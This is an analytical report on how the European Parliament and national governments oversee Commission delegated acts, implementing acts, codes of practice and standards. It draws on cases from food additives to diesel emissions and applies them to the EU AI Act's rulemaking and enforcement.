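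The Commission has also backed down without any threat of a veto. In 2008 it proposed to allow body scanners at airports as part of a larger measure on aviation security. The responsible committee, transport, did not plan to object. Members of the civil liberties committee put a non-binding resolution to the full Parliament, and it passed with 361 votes in favour, 16 against and 181 abstentions. An objection would have needed more than 390 votes. The commissioner withdrew the measure anyway, after an outcry in the press and in several capitals. Counting this case as latent control would probably mean crediting the veto with an effect of publicity.

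Kaeding and Hardacre found that the Commission also lobbied MEPs in defence of its measures, at times with surprising intensity. This suggests that the Commission does not always give way, but also that it believes Parliament has some power over the outcome.

The need for an absolute majority clearly makes objecting harder in close cases. On 6 May 2009 MEPs voted in the same sitting on new energy labels for televisions and fridges, which shared the same design. An objection needed 393 votes. Parliament rejected the television labels with 399 votes against them, but the fridge labels went through because only 389 MEPs voted against them.

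But the need for an absolute majority explains only some of the failures. Of the 27 unsuccessful objections in Kaeding's count, 16 failed in committee, where they needed only a simple majority. Ten of those 16 concerned farm payments and farm produce and may well have been part of one dispute.

Parliament can express an opinion on the Commission's implementing acts but cannot veto them. Between 2019 and 2024 MEPs passed 50 resolutions stating that the Commission had exceeded its powers in such acts, but vetoed only six delegated acts. The resolutions are easier to pass because they need only a majority of the votes cast and have no legal effect, and some MEPs who support them might hesitate to block a rule. Still, given this contrast, it seems unlikely that MEPs veto so rarely because they are nearly always content.

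The evidence supports a modest version of latent control. The Commission sometimes makes concessions when a committee is close to objecting, particularly on subjects that have an active committee or attract public attention. Nobody has shown that it routinely shapes its drafts around what Parliament wants.

### Four measures that MEPs found too lax

Some of the disputes that did reach a vote were about safety, and in these MEPs asked for more protection than the Commission offered. They suggest what an objection can achieve and what that depends on.

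The closest vote concerned thrombin, or "meat glue", an enzyme from cattle and pig blood that sticks pieces of meat together so they look like a single cut. The Commission wanted to add it to the list of permitted food additives, and the European Food Safety Authority had found it safe. MEPs thought it did nothing for consumers and might mislead them. On 19 May 2010 they objected with 370 votes, one more than they needed. The objection left the existing list in place, without thrombin, so the enzyme remained unauthorised.

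In February 2016 MEPs rejected an objection from the environment committee to new emission rules for diesel cars. Volkswagen had admitted a few months earlier that its diesel cars detected laboratory tests and polluted less during them. The EU was about to introduce tests on real roads, and the Commission and the member states had agreed to let new diesel models emit 2.1 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides in these tests at first and 1.5 times later. The objection received 317 votes in favour and 323 against, with 61 abstentions. It needed 376 votes in favour, so it would have fallen far short even if slightly more MEPs had voted for it than against.

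The consequences of blocking the measure help to explain why so many MEPs did not vote to block it. Without it, inspectors could have kept measuring emissions on the road, but no specific limit for the new test would have applied until the Commission and the member states agreed on another text. Cars would still have had to pass the laboratory test, which many passed while emitting several times the limit in traffic. Opponents of the objection feared a long delay and preferred a lenient limit to none, while supporters expected a stricter proposal soon.

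The Commission adopted the measure that April, promising to review the margins, and later cut the 1.5 to 1.43. Paris, Brussels and Madrid sued. In 2018 the General Court agreed that the Commission had no power to relax the limit, but in 2022 the Court of Justice set that judgment aside because the cities had no right to bring the case. Meanwhile, in 2019, the Commission had asked Parliament and the Council to put the margins into the law itself. The European Parliament's mid-term report cites this proposal as one where talks stalled over which kind of Commission act should settle the details.

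MEPs did better with endocrine disruptors, chemicals that interfere with hormones. EU law bars most of them from pesticides but left the Commission to define which chemicals count. The Commission's 2017 draft, already more than three years late, exempted some substances that kill pests by disrupting their hormones. On 4 October 2017 MEPs objected by 389 votes to 235, with 70 abstentions, arguing that the Commission had no power to create such an exemption. Rough interim criteria in the pesticides law stayed in force. The Commission removed the exemption, won the member states' approval in December and adopted the stricter text in April 2018. This is the clearest success of the four cases, since MEPs got a better rule after only about six months.

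The nanomaterials case of 2024 is the only one of the four that involved a delegated act. Food makers must use the word "nano" to mark ingredients made of engineered nanomaterials, which are extremely small particles. The Commission wanted to count an ingredient as a nanomaterial only if at least half of its particles measured less than 100 nanometres. The existing definition had no such threshold, and the European Food Safety Authority had recommended a lower one, for example 10%, because of doubts about safety. MEPs objected on 24 April by 388 votes to 188, with 47 abstentions, just under six weeks after the Commission adopted the act.

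Parliament's database first listed the act as "enters into force" and later as "rejected", according to Parltrack's *Definition of 'engineered nanomaterials'* (2024), a page on a site that copies the database and logs every change to it. The later entry is correct, because the objection had met the 353-vote threshold then in force, so the old definition continued to apply. The Commission sent Parliament a written reply on 29 August 2024.

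This was the Commission's second defeat over the definition of engineered nanomaterials in food, which was also the subject of the first veto on Kaeding's list, in 2014. Losing twice on the same subject suggests that the Commission did not take care to anticipate Parliament's position. This did MEPs little harm, though, because the definition they preferred stayed in place for the ten years between the two vetoes.

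In the thrombin, pesticides and nanomaterials cases, MEPs could accept the rule that applied after a veto, but in the car emissions case they could not be sure it would be acceptable. Four hand-picked cases prove little, but they fit the earlier argument that a veto's value depends on the rule that applies after it. Of the AI Act measures discussed above, a higher compute threshold would resemble the nanomaterials act, and the machinery safeguards are closer to the car emissions measure.

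### A veto can also stop a stricter rule

In July 2026 MEPs used the veto to block stronger environmental protection. The Commission had classed soy as a crop whose cultivation drives deforestation, so by 2030 soy biodiesel would no longer count towards the EU's renewable energy targets. According to the European Parliament's *Introducing a trajectory to gradually decrease the contribution of high indirect land-use* (2026), MEPs objected by 388 votes to 248, with 24 abstentions. They criticised the Commission for counting deforestation from 2014 instead of 2008 and for treating soy grown in Europe like soy from South America. Their objection also blocked a part of the act they said they supported, the phasing out of palm oil biofuels, and they asked the Commission to put that part in a new act.

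The same Parliament has declined to block a simplification in which the Commission shortened the reports that companies must publish on how green their activities are, and relaxed some of the tests for whether an activity harms the environment. HowTheyVote.eu's *Objection pursuant to Rule 114(3)* (2025) lists 230 MEPs in favour of an objection, 402 against and 28 abstaining. Since most of those voting opposed the objection, a lower voting threshold would not have helped the objectors.

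Two votes don't establish a pattern, but they matter for the AI Act because the same MEPs will still be in office in August 2027, when the acts that limit duties for AI in products are due. MEPs who want less regulation can also use the veto. If the Commission added a new use of AI to the high-risk list, 361 MEPs could block the addition, and the shorter list would stay in place.

### How one could find out

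To measure latent control, a researcher would need to know what the Commission wanted before it took Parliament into account. Part of the evidence is public, because since 2016 the Commission has generally published draft delegated acts for four weeks of comments. The researcher could collect the changes that MEPs requested in letters and committee meetings, compare the draft with the adopted text, and record which requests the Commission met.

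The comparison would need a control group, because the Commission might accept a request simply because it was sensible. Implementing acts could serve as one, since MEPs comment on them too but cannot block them. If the Commission met 40% of requests on delegated acts and 15% on similar implementing acts from the same department, the difference of 25 percentage points would be a first estimate of the veto's effect. That estimate could still be biased, because legislators choose which decisions go into which kind of act and may reserve delegated acts for the subjects they care about most.

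The fallback, meaning the rule that would apply after a veto, provides a sharper test of why the Commission gives way. If the Commission fears a veto, it should give way more often when MEPs would be content with the fallback, whereas the fallback should make no difference if the Commission is trying to avoid bad publicity. The body scanner case suggests that publicity matters and the four safety cases suggest that the fallback does, so both motives may well play a part.

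Even this design would miss concessions that the Commission makes before it publishes a draft. Interviews and leaked early versions could reveal some of them. Kaeding interviewed officials in both chambers, but used the interviews to check the count of vetoes and left studying the negotiations to future research.

### Who gains from informal bargaining?

If threats to object work, any group that can get an MEP to make one can benefit. Kaeding and Stack worry that informal bargaining makes it easier for interest groups to win concessions, because a group that would need 361 votes to block an act might need only one well-placed member to have it changed. Kaeding describes something close to this as normal practice in the financial field. Stakeholders tell interested MEPs what they dislike about a draft, and the MEPs raise it with the Commission.

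MEPs depend on outside help because they have few staff and little time. A lobbyist who has followed a file for years can hand over a finished analysis within days. The votes on energy labels drew the heaviest lobbying that Kaeding and Hardacre observed under the older procedure. Parliament sided with the European consumer organisation on televisions and with the manufacturers on fridges.

Kaeding and Hardacre are less worried about lobbyists influencing Parliament. They regard lobbying Parliament as a last resort, because lobbyists approach the Commission's officials and the national experts long before they approach MEPs, and a veto usually only delays a measure. In the dispute over loop belts, MEPs suspected that airlines had already influenced the people who wrote the rules because they didn't want to give up seats to small children. If the MEPs were right, Parliament corrected the industry's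 influence.

That reassurance is weaker for AI. The companies that build the largest models know far more about them than any MEP's office does, and a request to adjust how a measure counts training compute can sound purely technical. If an MEP persuades the Commission to drop an item from a list of required documents, there may be no public record of who asked for it, whereas a formal objection is tabled with reasons and anyone can look up how each MEP voted.

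## How much control do member-state committees give over implementing acts?

Committees give national governments real influence over implementing acts, but those governments can permanently block one only if at least 15 of the 27, representing at least 65% of the EU's population, vote against it. Parliament has no vote. An implementing act is a Commission measure that sets uniform conditions for applying a law, such as the steps the Commission must follow before fining a company. Unlike a delegated act, it cannot amend or add to the law.

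Applying EU law is in principle the job of national governments. According to *Assessing the Post-Lisbon European Union’s System of Delegated Powers at Fifteen* (Hofmann, Coman-Kund and Xhaferri, 2025), the legislators can give this job to the Commission where the whole EU needs the same rules, and in return national governments supervise how the Commission does it. They do this through committees of national officials, a system called comitology that dates from the 1960s.

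### From draft to vote

The AI Act's implementing acts go through the examination procedure, one of two set out in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 182/2011* (2011). Each member state sends a representative to the committee, and a Commission official chairs it without voting. The chair normally sends out the draft at least 14 days before the meeting. Until the vote, any member can suggest amendments, and the chair must explain how they were handled. Governments have no such right over delegated acts.

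A committee needs the same qualified majority to approve a draft as to reject it. If neither side reaches that majority, the committee has delivered "no opinion", and what happens next depends on the draft's subject and how many governments voted against it.

| Result of the vote | In the first committee | In the appeal committee |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified majority in favour | The Commission must adopt the draft | The Commission must adopt the draft |
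| No opinion, with at most 13 governments against | The Commission may adopt it, except on certain subjects | The Commission may adopt it |
| No opinion, with 14 or more against | The Commission may not adopt it | The Commission may adopt it |
| Qualified majority against | The Commission may not adopt it | The Commission may not adopt it |

The excepted subjects include taxation, financial services and the protection of human health or safety. A statute can also provide that "no opinion" always blocks a draft, but the AI Act does not. Whether a divided committee holds up an AI measure therefore depends on whether the measure concerns health or safety. Requirements for medical software clearly qualify and rules on paying outside experts clearly don't, but lawyers could dispute many of the cases in between.

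Suppose the Commission drafts technical requirements for software that ranks emergency calls by urgency. Twelve governments vote for the draft, nine vote against it because they find it too lax, and six abstain. Twelve votes are too few to approve the draft, and because it concerns people's health, the Commission cannot adopt it yet. The Commission can submit an amended text to the committee within two months or send the original to the appeal committee within one month.

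The appeal committee also consists of one representative per government, often a more senior one, and has two months to give its opinion. If every government votes as before, the result is again "no opinion", and this time the Commission may adopt the draft unchanged. The nine critics have gained a delay of at most about three months and a chance to bargain. They would need six more governments to defeat the draft, and the fifteen together would have to represent at least 65% of the EU's population.

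The six governments that abstained helped delay the draft at the first vote but helped it through at the second. A government can therefore look cautious without stopping a draft by abstaining both times.

Governments have more control over implementing acts than over delegated acts. The threshold is 15 governments, compared with the 20 that the Council needs to object to a delegated act, and governments can get the text changed before they vote.

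### Parliament can complain but not block

Parliament and the Council can each tell the Commission at any time that a draft implementing act exceeds the Commission's powers under the statute. The Commission must then review the draft and report whether it will keep, amend or withdraw it, but it is free to keep the draft. Only objections about the Commission's powers trigger this review. If MEPs thought the rules for emergency calls were lawful but too weak, they could pass a resolution saying so, but the Commission would not have to review the draft.

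A court can do more than a resolution if the Commission has gone too far. In a 2023 case about value added tax, C-695/20, the Court of Justice repeated that an implementing measure may only specify what a law contains. It may not amend or supplement the law, even in its non-essential elements. A court would probably strike down an implementing act that openly removed a duty from the AI Act, but it might well uphold one that specified the same duty in an undemanding way, because implementing acts are meant to specify duties.

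MEPs can at least see the drafts, because the Commission must make agendas and texts available to Parliament when it sends them to committee members. Parliament fought for this kind of access using powers unrelated to the committees. *Comitology and Parliamentarisation* (Georgiev, 2012) traces the dispute back to September 1983, when Parliament withheld part of the Commission's funding because it knew too little about how the committees worked. Parliament released the money after the Commission produced a report on them. Even so, the Council's 1987 decision on committee procedures gave Parliament no role. When Parliament challenged the decision in court, the judges held that it had no right to sue.

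In the 1990s Parliament also delayed legislation and again used the budget to obtain information. MEPs who dislike an implementing act under the AI Act have similar leverage, since the Commission will need their votes on its budget and on later laws. But they would have to care enough about one technical measure to use that leverage.

The public sees less than MEPs do. A register shows the result of each committee vote, but people seeking the votes of individual governments have had to go to court. In June 2023 the General Court annulled one of the Commission's refusals to release these votes, finding that disclosure would not seriously undermine decision-making in that case. The Commission appealed. If a government argues for strict AI rules at home but votes for lenient ones in Brussels, there is therefore a fair chance that nobody will notice.

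### What the committee decides under the AI Act

*Secondary Legislation / Implementing Acts*, a Portuguese government overview from mid-2026, lists six implementing acts that the Commission had to adopt under the AI Act and five that it could adopt if needed. The July amendments then replaced some implementing acts with guidance, which no committee votes on. The table below covers eight of the eleven and shows what would happen if the committee blocked each one.

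| Article | What the act settles | Situation without the act |
|---|---|---|
| 37 | Suspends a notified body that no longer meets the requirements, if its own government does nothing | The body goes on assessing products |
| 41 | Common specifications, which stand in for missing technical standards | Companies work out for themselves how to comply |
| 56 | Common rules for general-purpose models, if the code of practice is unfinished or inadequate | Providers choose their own way of meeting their duties |
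| 58 | How regulatory sandboxes work, in which companies try out AI under an authority's supervision | Each country makes its own arrangements |
| 60 | What a plan for testing high-risk AI in real conditions must contain | Companies decide how much detail to give |
| 68 | The scientific panel, whose independent experts can warn the AI Office about dangerous models | The AI Office has no panel to warn it |
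| 92 | How the Commission evaluates a general-purpose model | The Commission has the power but no detailed procedure |
| 101 | Proceedings and safeguards before the Commission fines a model provider | A fined company can argue in court that it lacked the promised safeguards |

In almost every row, blocking the act leaves a duty harder to apply or enforce. Governments that want strict rules therefore gain little by voting down a weak draft, and their best chance is to improve it before the vote. A government that wants light rules may be content if nothing is adopted. In the earlier bargaining example, a right to object was nearly worthless for the same reason, because the fallback was weak.

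The Commission adopted the rules on the scientific panel in March 2025 and published a draft on sandboxes for comment that December. The acts on evaluating models and imposing fines matter most for enforcement, because the AI Office has had the power to do both since August 2026 and will want its first decisions to hold up in court. Those acts could also weaken enforcement without changing any of companies' duties. If a company had many months to answer each charge and could demand a new hearing whenever the AI Office found more evidence, a case could last longer than the model stayed on the market.

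The Artificial Intelligence Committee, which votes on these acts, was set up in 2024, met once that year and voted on nothing, according to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025). In the same year, all the committees run by the same Commission department, which handles digital policy, delivered 43 opinions between them. Every one was positive, which gives some idea of what to expect from the Artificial Intelligence Committee.

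### How often governments refuse

Across all subjects, committee refusals are about as rare as vetoes of delegated acts. According to the European Commission's *Working of committees in 2023* (2024), 334 committees delivered 2,039 opinions that year and the Commission adopted 1,916 implementing acts. Votes ended in "no opinion" 31 times, about 1.5% of the total. Committees gave one negative opinion, on a draft about labelling two food ingredients, and the Commission withdrew it.

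Near-unanimity could mean that the committees work well. A Commission official who needs the support of 15 governments has reason to change a draft until they are satisfied, and the vote then confirms a deal already made. Research published by Siderius and Brandsma in 2016 supports this reading. They found the Commission keener to accommodate governments when drafting implementing acts than when drafting delegated ones, which they attributed to the Council almost never vetoing a delegated act.

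Some of the agreement probably comes from governments that did not reply, though. In 2023 the committees held 650 meetings but ran 1,242 written procedures, in which members receive a draft and a deadline, and any government that does not reply counts as agreeing. Any one government that objects can easily stop a written procedure and force a meeting. But its officials have to read the draft first, and a small ministry may not have anyone who understands how to evaluate an AI model.

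The appeal committee's record in 2022 and 2023 gives little reason to rely on it to stop a bad measure. It reached no opinion on any of the 13 drafts it considered in 2022 or the 22 it considered in 2023, so the decision went back to the Commission each time. The Commission adopted all 22 of the 2023 drafts, nearly all of which concerned health and food safety.

The best-known of these cases concerned glyphosate, the world's most widely used weedkiller. In late 2023 the Commission proposed to renew glyphosate's approval, and neither the first committee nor the appeal committee reached a majority for or against. France and Germany were among the member states that abstained. The Commission then renewed the approval for ten years.

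The Commission dislikes this arrangement too. It complains that the law can oblige it to decide on an authorisation when governments will not take a position. In 2017 it proposed changing the appeal committee's rules for such cases, but by the end of 2023 Parliament and the Council still disagreed widely on the proposal.

### Who decides which kind of act it will be

MEPs can veto delegated acts but not implementing acts, so it matters a good deal which kind the statute calls for. The Treaty distinguishes "supplementing" a law from "implementing" it, but Hofmann and colleagues find it hard to imagine how anyone could implement a rule without adding some detail to it. Parliament and the Council therefore bargain over the choice while they negotiate the statute. The Court of Justice has largely left the choice to them and will intervene only if they make a manifest error.

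In *Legislative Control over Executive Law‐making*, Yordanova and Zhelyazkova (2019) used a new dataset of laws passed since the Lisbon Treaty and found that the Council and Parliament were more likely to agree on delegated acts when a law was complex and when the Council saw Parliament as an ally against the Commission. Parliament did not get a say where its involvement could have moved policy away from what the Council wanted.

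In the earlier bargaining example, both chambers preferred a stricter rule than the Commission's 30. The Council could accept a delegated act, because Parliament's veto would mostly move the rule in the direction the Council wanted. But if the Council also wanted 30, Parliament's veto could only move the rule away from what governments wanted, so they would insist on an implementing act. MEPs would then have no veto when neither the Commission nor the Council wanted a stricter rule.

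This tendency appears across many laws, but it does not explain any single choice in the AI Act. Parliament did secure a veto over changes to the compute threshold and the high-risk list, which are probably the two provisions most worth protecting. It can also reject a statute that gives it too little control. In 1994, it did so with a law on telephone services, partly because of a dispute over committees.

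### Do governments comply better with what they helped to write?

Yordanova and Zhelyazkova (2024), in *Delegating legislative powers to the European Commission*, tested three predictions about whether governments comply better with implementing acts or delegated acts. If committees let governments shape implementing acts, governments might carry them out more willingly, whereas a government that the Commission had ignored could retaliate by applying the rules late or badly. Informal consultation might give governments as much influence over delegated acts as over implementing acts, in which case compliance should not differ. Or the Council might allow delegated acts only on uncontroversial matters, in which case governments should comply with them better.

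Yordanova and Zhelyazkova studied all 84 directives that the Commission adopted between December 2009 and the end of 2016. Directives are EU laws that each country must write into its own law by a deadline. The 2019 conference version of the paper divides the 84 into 33 delegated and 51 implementing directives. With 28 member states at the time, that makes 2,352 pairs of a country and a directive. A country counted as late if it reported no national measure within six weeks of the deadline.

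Governments complied better with delegated directives, over which they had less formal control, than with implementing ones. They were late in 547 of the pairs, 163 of which concerned delegated directives. They were late in about 18% of cases for delegated directives and 27% for implementing ones. After adjusting for factors such as subject, text length and the time allowed, Yordanova and Zhelyazkova estimate the gap at 16 percentage points.

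The most likely explanation is the third, that contentious matters end up in committees, so the result is not evidence that committees make compliance worse. It does suggest that a seat on the committee is not enough to make a government carry out a rule it dislikes.

The study's second measure gives weaker support. It counts the formal letters with which the Commission opens proceedings against a country that has broken EU law. The raw share of pairs with such a letter was about 20% for both kinds of directive, and a difference appears only after the statistical adjustments. Both measures record only whether a country transposed a directive on time, not whether it did so correctly.

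The AI Act is a regulation and applies directly without national legislation, so late transposition is not the main danger. Governments can still fail to appoint inspectors or give them enough money, and the study did not measure that.

### Whose interests the committee protects

A committee moves a measure towards what governments want, which may be more or less than the statute requires. In the bargaining example, governments want 50 and the statute requires 60. If the statute's 60 applied whenever a draft failed, governments would accept any draft from 40 to 60, because each is at least as close to 50 as the statute is. The Commission could therefore set the rule as low as 40, well below the statute.

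Governments have reasons to prefer lighter AI rules. Their companies may build the systems, their police may use them, and their authorities must pay for much of the supervision. During the AI Act negotiations in November 2023, France, Germany and Italy jointly opposed binding rules for the models that underlie most AI products and proposed codes of conduct instead. These three countries have nearly half the EU's population, so with any fourth government they can prevent a committee from approving a strict draft or from rejecting a lenient one.

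In the diesel emissions case, a committee of national experts weakened a safety measure. The Commission had first proposed tighter margins, but the experts, some from countries with large car industries, held out for looser ones. Parliament could vote on the result because the measure fell under the older procedure with scrutiny. MEPs would have no vote if the committee loosened an implementing act under the AI Act in the same way.

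Governments can also be stricter than the Commission, especially on health, and then the committee helps anyone who wants the statute applied in full. Legislators who leave a safety duty to an implementing act are relying on at least 15 governments, including future ones, to want that duty to work.

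## What can legislators do about codes, guidelines, standards and inaction?

Parliament and the Council cannot veto codes of practice, guidelines or technical standards, and they have nothing to veto when the Commission fails to act. They can object to a technical standard, but the Commission decides whether the objection succeeds. Otherwise they depend on persuasion, publicity, the budget and the courts. These tools have worked better against missed deadlines than against lenient texts.

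### Why voluntary texts matter

The AI Act doesn't list the tests that providers of the most capable models must run to assess systemic risks. Providers can turn instead to the code of practice, a voluntary document that independent experts wrote for the AI Office. The European Union's *Recital 117* calls such codes a "central tool" for complying with the Act. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) says that providers who sign the code get less paperwork and more legal certainty than those who prove compliance another way.

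If the code omitted a risk that the Act covers, providers would still have a legal duty to assess it, and a court could confirm this, but only if someone brought a case. The AI Office, which enforces the duty, is unlikely to fine a company for following a code that the Commission has endorsed, so in practice the omission would be close to an exemption from the Act.

| Text | Who writes it | What a company gains by following it | What Parliament can do | What governments can do |
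|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonised standard | CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards bodies | Authorities presume that it complies | Object, after which the Commission decides | Object, and vote in committee on some of the decisions |
| Code of practice | Independent experts, for the AI Office | An accepted way to show compliance | Comment | Give an opinion through the AI Board, where each government has a seat |
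| Guidelines | The Commission | It knows how the Commission reads the law | Comment | Comment through the AI Board |

None of these texts formally supplements or amends the Act, so the veto over delegated acts does not cover them, however heavily companies rely on them. Torchio and Goodger (2025) compared the code's four versions for the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank. In *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, they point out that EU law regulates how standards are made but not how codes are drafted. That leaves much of the drafting process to the Commission.

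### Contesting a harmonised standard

Article 11 of EU Regulation 1025/2012 lets the European Parliament or any member state object that a harmonised standard does not fully meet the requirements of the law it supports. According to a Parliament summary, Parliament received this right because it passes laws on an equal footing with the Council.

Suppose CEN and CENELEC publish a standard on human oversight that lets one employee supervise 500 automated loan decisions an hour. MEPs doubt that anyone can check a decision in seven seconds, so Parliament sends the Commission a detailed explanation of its objection. Parliament has no vote on what happens next. Companies that follow the standard are presumed to comply only once the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. If the Commission has not yet published the reference, it consults a committee of national officials,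 whose opinion does not bind it, and then publishes the reference, publishes it with restrictions, or refuses to publish it. If the reference is already published, the Commission must put its decision to keep, restrict or withdraw it to a committee vote under the examination procedure.

A successful objection protects the duty well, because the requirement in the statute still applies. After Germany objected to a standard for diggers and other earth-moving machines, the Commission decided in January 2015 that following the standard would no longer count as proof that drivers could see well enough to avoid hitting people. Manufacturers still had to give drivers a clear view, but they had to prove it in some other way.

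Article 11 is therefore weak only because the Commission judges the objection and may not want to reject a standard it has awaited for years. MEPs will have a chance to change this. The Commission planned to propose a revision of the regulation at the end of the third quarter of 2026, according to KAN's *Another Roadmap for the Revision of the Standardization Regulation Takes Shape*, and Parliament will have to vote on any new law. ANEC, a consumer organisation, wants the revision to include clearer instructions to the standards bodies and to keep the Commission finally responsible for checking that standards comply with EU law, according to CEN-CENELEC's summary, *ANEC's position on the Revision of Regulation (EU) 1025/2012*.

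### The dispute over the code of practice

The experts began work on the code in September 2024 and published three drafts before the final version. In the first draft, providers had to treat large-scale disinformation and discrimination as systemic risks. In the third, from March 2025, risks to democracy and fundamental rights had moved to a list "for potential consideration". Meyer (2025) reports in *Don't water down Europe's AI rules to please Trump, EU lawmakers warn* that the official summary of changes described them as risks that providers "may choose to assess and mitigate in the future". Torchio and Goodger find a similar optional list in the second draft and think it already covered discrimination, whereas Meyer finds that providers still had to treat discrimination as a systemic risk at that stage.

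On 25 March 2025, eight people who had negotiated the AI Act wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology. Seven were current or former MEPs from four political groups, including Benifei. The eighth, Carme Artigas, negotiated for the governments during Spain's presidency of the Council. They called narrowing a law through a code of practice "dangerous, undemocratic" and asked Virkkunen to reject any code that did so.

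The signatories' legal argument was that the drafters had confused the test for which models are covered with the list of harms that providers must look for. The Act uses a model's capabilities or reach to decide whether it counts as a systemic risk. If it does, its provider must assess risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The signatories also invoked the rule that legislators may not delegate the essential elements of a law.

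The drafters could answer that the Act defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of these models, and that a small, old model can discriminate against job applicants as easily as a new one. This might justify leaving out a particular kind of discrimination, but hardly making the whole category optional, since the same definition explicitly mentions fundamental rights.

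Others thought the draft was too strict. A critic on the constitutional law site Verfassungsblog (2025) argued that it demanded more than the Act does, and that the Commission would exceed its implementing powers if it approved the draft without changes.

The first replies were cautious. A Commission spokesperson told Meyer the Commission would answer the letter in due course and would not take a position on the code until the final draft. Marietje Schaake, a former MEP and one of the code's drafters, noted the suggestions and said the drafters looked forward to engaging with everyone involved. Benifei and other negotiators had met the AI Office's experts on the day they sent the letter, and Benifei was hopeful afterwards.

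The final code, published on 10 July 2025, no longer has the optional list. Signatories must always assess four risks: cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They must also examine whether their model poses other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, and document their analysis.

A model that ranks job applicants might mark down people with foreign names. The March draft would have let its provider choose not to consider discrimination at all. The final code requires the provider to consider whether the problem is systemic and record its reasons. The provider can still conclude that it is not and skip the full assessment, but the AI Office can read those reasons and challenge them.

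The negotiators gave the code a mixed verdict. Benifei and Michael McNamara, who co-chair Parliament's working group on the Act, welcomed it as a practical framework and thought it balanced the demands of industry and civil society despite heavy lobbying, according to CADE's *European Parliament working group welcomes GPAI Code of Practice finalisation* (2025). But both also joined Axel Voss, Sergey Lagodinsky and Kim van Sparrentak in another letter to the Commission. According to IAPP, an association of privacy and AI governance professionals, the five MEPs complained that the Commission had allowed last-minute cuts to public transparency and weaker provisions on assessing and reducing risk. They also asked why Parliament had not been consulted on the final draft when most providers had reportedly received the full text.

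Virkkunen praised the code as "co-designed by AI stakeholders" and "aligned with their needs". CCIA Europe, an industry association, still found it too prescriptive. Torchio and Goodger consider it an acceptable compromise. They welcome the requirement for outside evaluation and the end of the two-tier list of risks, but regret that the drafters removed protection for whistleblowers and that the AI Office receives full reports only when a model is released. They also want the AI Office to add discrimination to the list.

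The March letter probably helped to make assessing fundamental rights compulsory again, because the change matches what the negotiators who signed it asked for and followed their meeting with the AI Office. However, civil society groups were pressing for the same change, so the negotiators don't deserve all the credit. The letter also didn't give them any say over the rest of the text. After conceding the most visible point, the drafters could still make other cuts without showing them to Parliament.

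### What governments gave up in 2026

The European Union's 2024 AI Act allowed for a vote by national governments on codes of practice (Article 56(6)) and required one on the template for monitoring high-risk systems after sale (Article 72(3)). The July 2026 amendments removed both votes. The Future of Life Institute reprints the new wording.

| Subject | 2024 text | 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| Who assesses a code (Article 56(6)) | The AI Office and the AI Board | The Commission, taking "utmost account" of the Board's opinion |
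| How the Commission can approve a code (Article 56(6)) | By an implementing act that makes it valid throughout the EU, after a committee vote | No power to approve by implementing act; the Commission publishes its assessment |
| Monitoring plan for high-risk systems (Article 72(3)) | An implementing act with a template and a list of contents, due by 2 February 2026, after a committee vote | Guidance with a template, due by 2 September 2027, taking "utmost account" of the Board's opinion |

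The 2024 text already required the AI Office and the Board to publish an assessment of codes. The amendments left that assessment as the only formal step and made the Commission solely responsible for it.

Governments lost less power over codes than the table suggests. The Commission never had to approve codes by implementing act, and it endorsed the code in August 2025 with an opinion instead. Under paragraph 9 of the European Union's *Article 56*, which the amendments did not change, it can still impose common rules by implementing act if a code is inadequate. Governments would vote on those rules in a committee. But the Commission's AI Office decides whether a code is inadequate, so governments get that vote only if the Commission first finds fault with a code it has overseen.

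The change to Article 72(3) matters more because the implementing act was compulsory. A monitoring plan sets out how a provider will collect information about its system's performance once customers are using it. For software that ranks emergency calls, the required contents might include a record of every call where a nurse overrode the ranking. A provider that left this out would break the law if an implementing act required it, but if the item appeared only in guidance, the provider could argue that its plan was good enough without it. Providers must still have a plan, but no binding text will list its contents, as the European Commission's *Article 72* shows.

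Governments can still advise through the Board, but they can't block a weak template. Parliament had no vote on either measure. It lost the right to see the drafts as committee documents and to require a review if the Commission exceeded its powers. The two chambers agreed to these changes themselves.

### Late standards and overdue guidelines

In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write standards for high-risk AI by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. According to the European Parliament's research service, by October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on how providers manage quality, and were still developing the others. The Commission had not yet asked for any standards for general-purpose models and was referring providers to the code of practice.

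A duty still applies when the standard for it is missing, but companies then have to work out for themselves how much oversight or testing is enough, and they ask for more time. Parliament and the Council gave the missing standards as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. The late standards therefore weakened the duties indirectly, by helping lead to a change in the law.

Legislators have little power over the standards bodies, which are private organisations and can refuse a request. The Commission can withhold part of their funding, because some EU grants are paid only if a standard arrives on time. It can also use an implementing act to write common specifications in place of a missing standard. The 2026 amendments oblige it to request standards that cover the AI Act and product safety laws together "without undue delay", but they set no penalty if those standards are late too.

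The Commission's guidelines on the transparency duties for chatbots and deepfakes were late too, like those on high-risk systems. The Commission still listed them as a draft days before the duties began on 2 August 2026. The template for assessing a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights may be ready in time. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission is taking comments on a draft until 15 January 2027, more than ten months before organisations must start using it.

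### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office has opened no formal proceedings and imposed no fines in its first four months with full powers. On 20 July 2026, however, the Commission adopted the rules it needs to evaluate models and fine providers. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) sets out these rules, including those on technical access to models, companies' right to see the file, and time limits. They took effect on 10 August, eight days after the powers did.

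Later that month it sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 providers, according to Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices*. On 11 September a Commission spokesperson said that providers had to get their advanced models under control and that the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had never before publicly raised a recall in connection with specific incidents.

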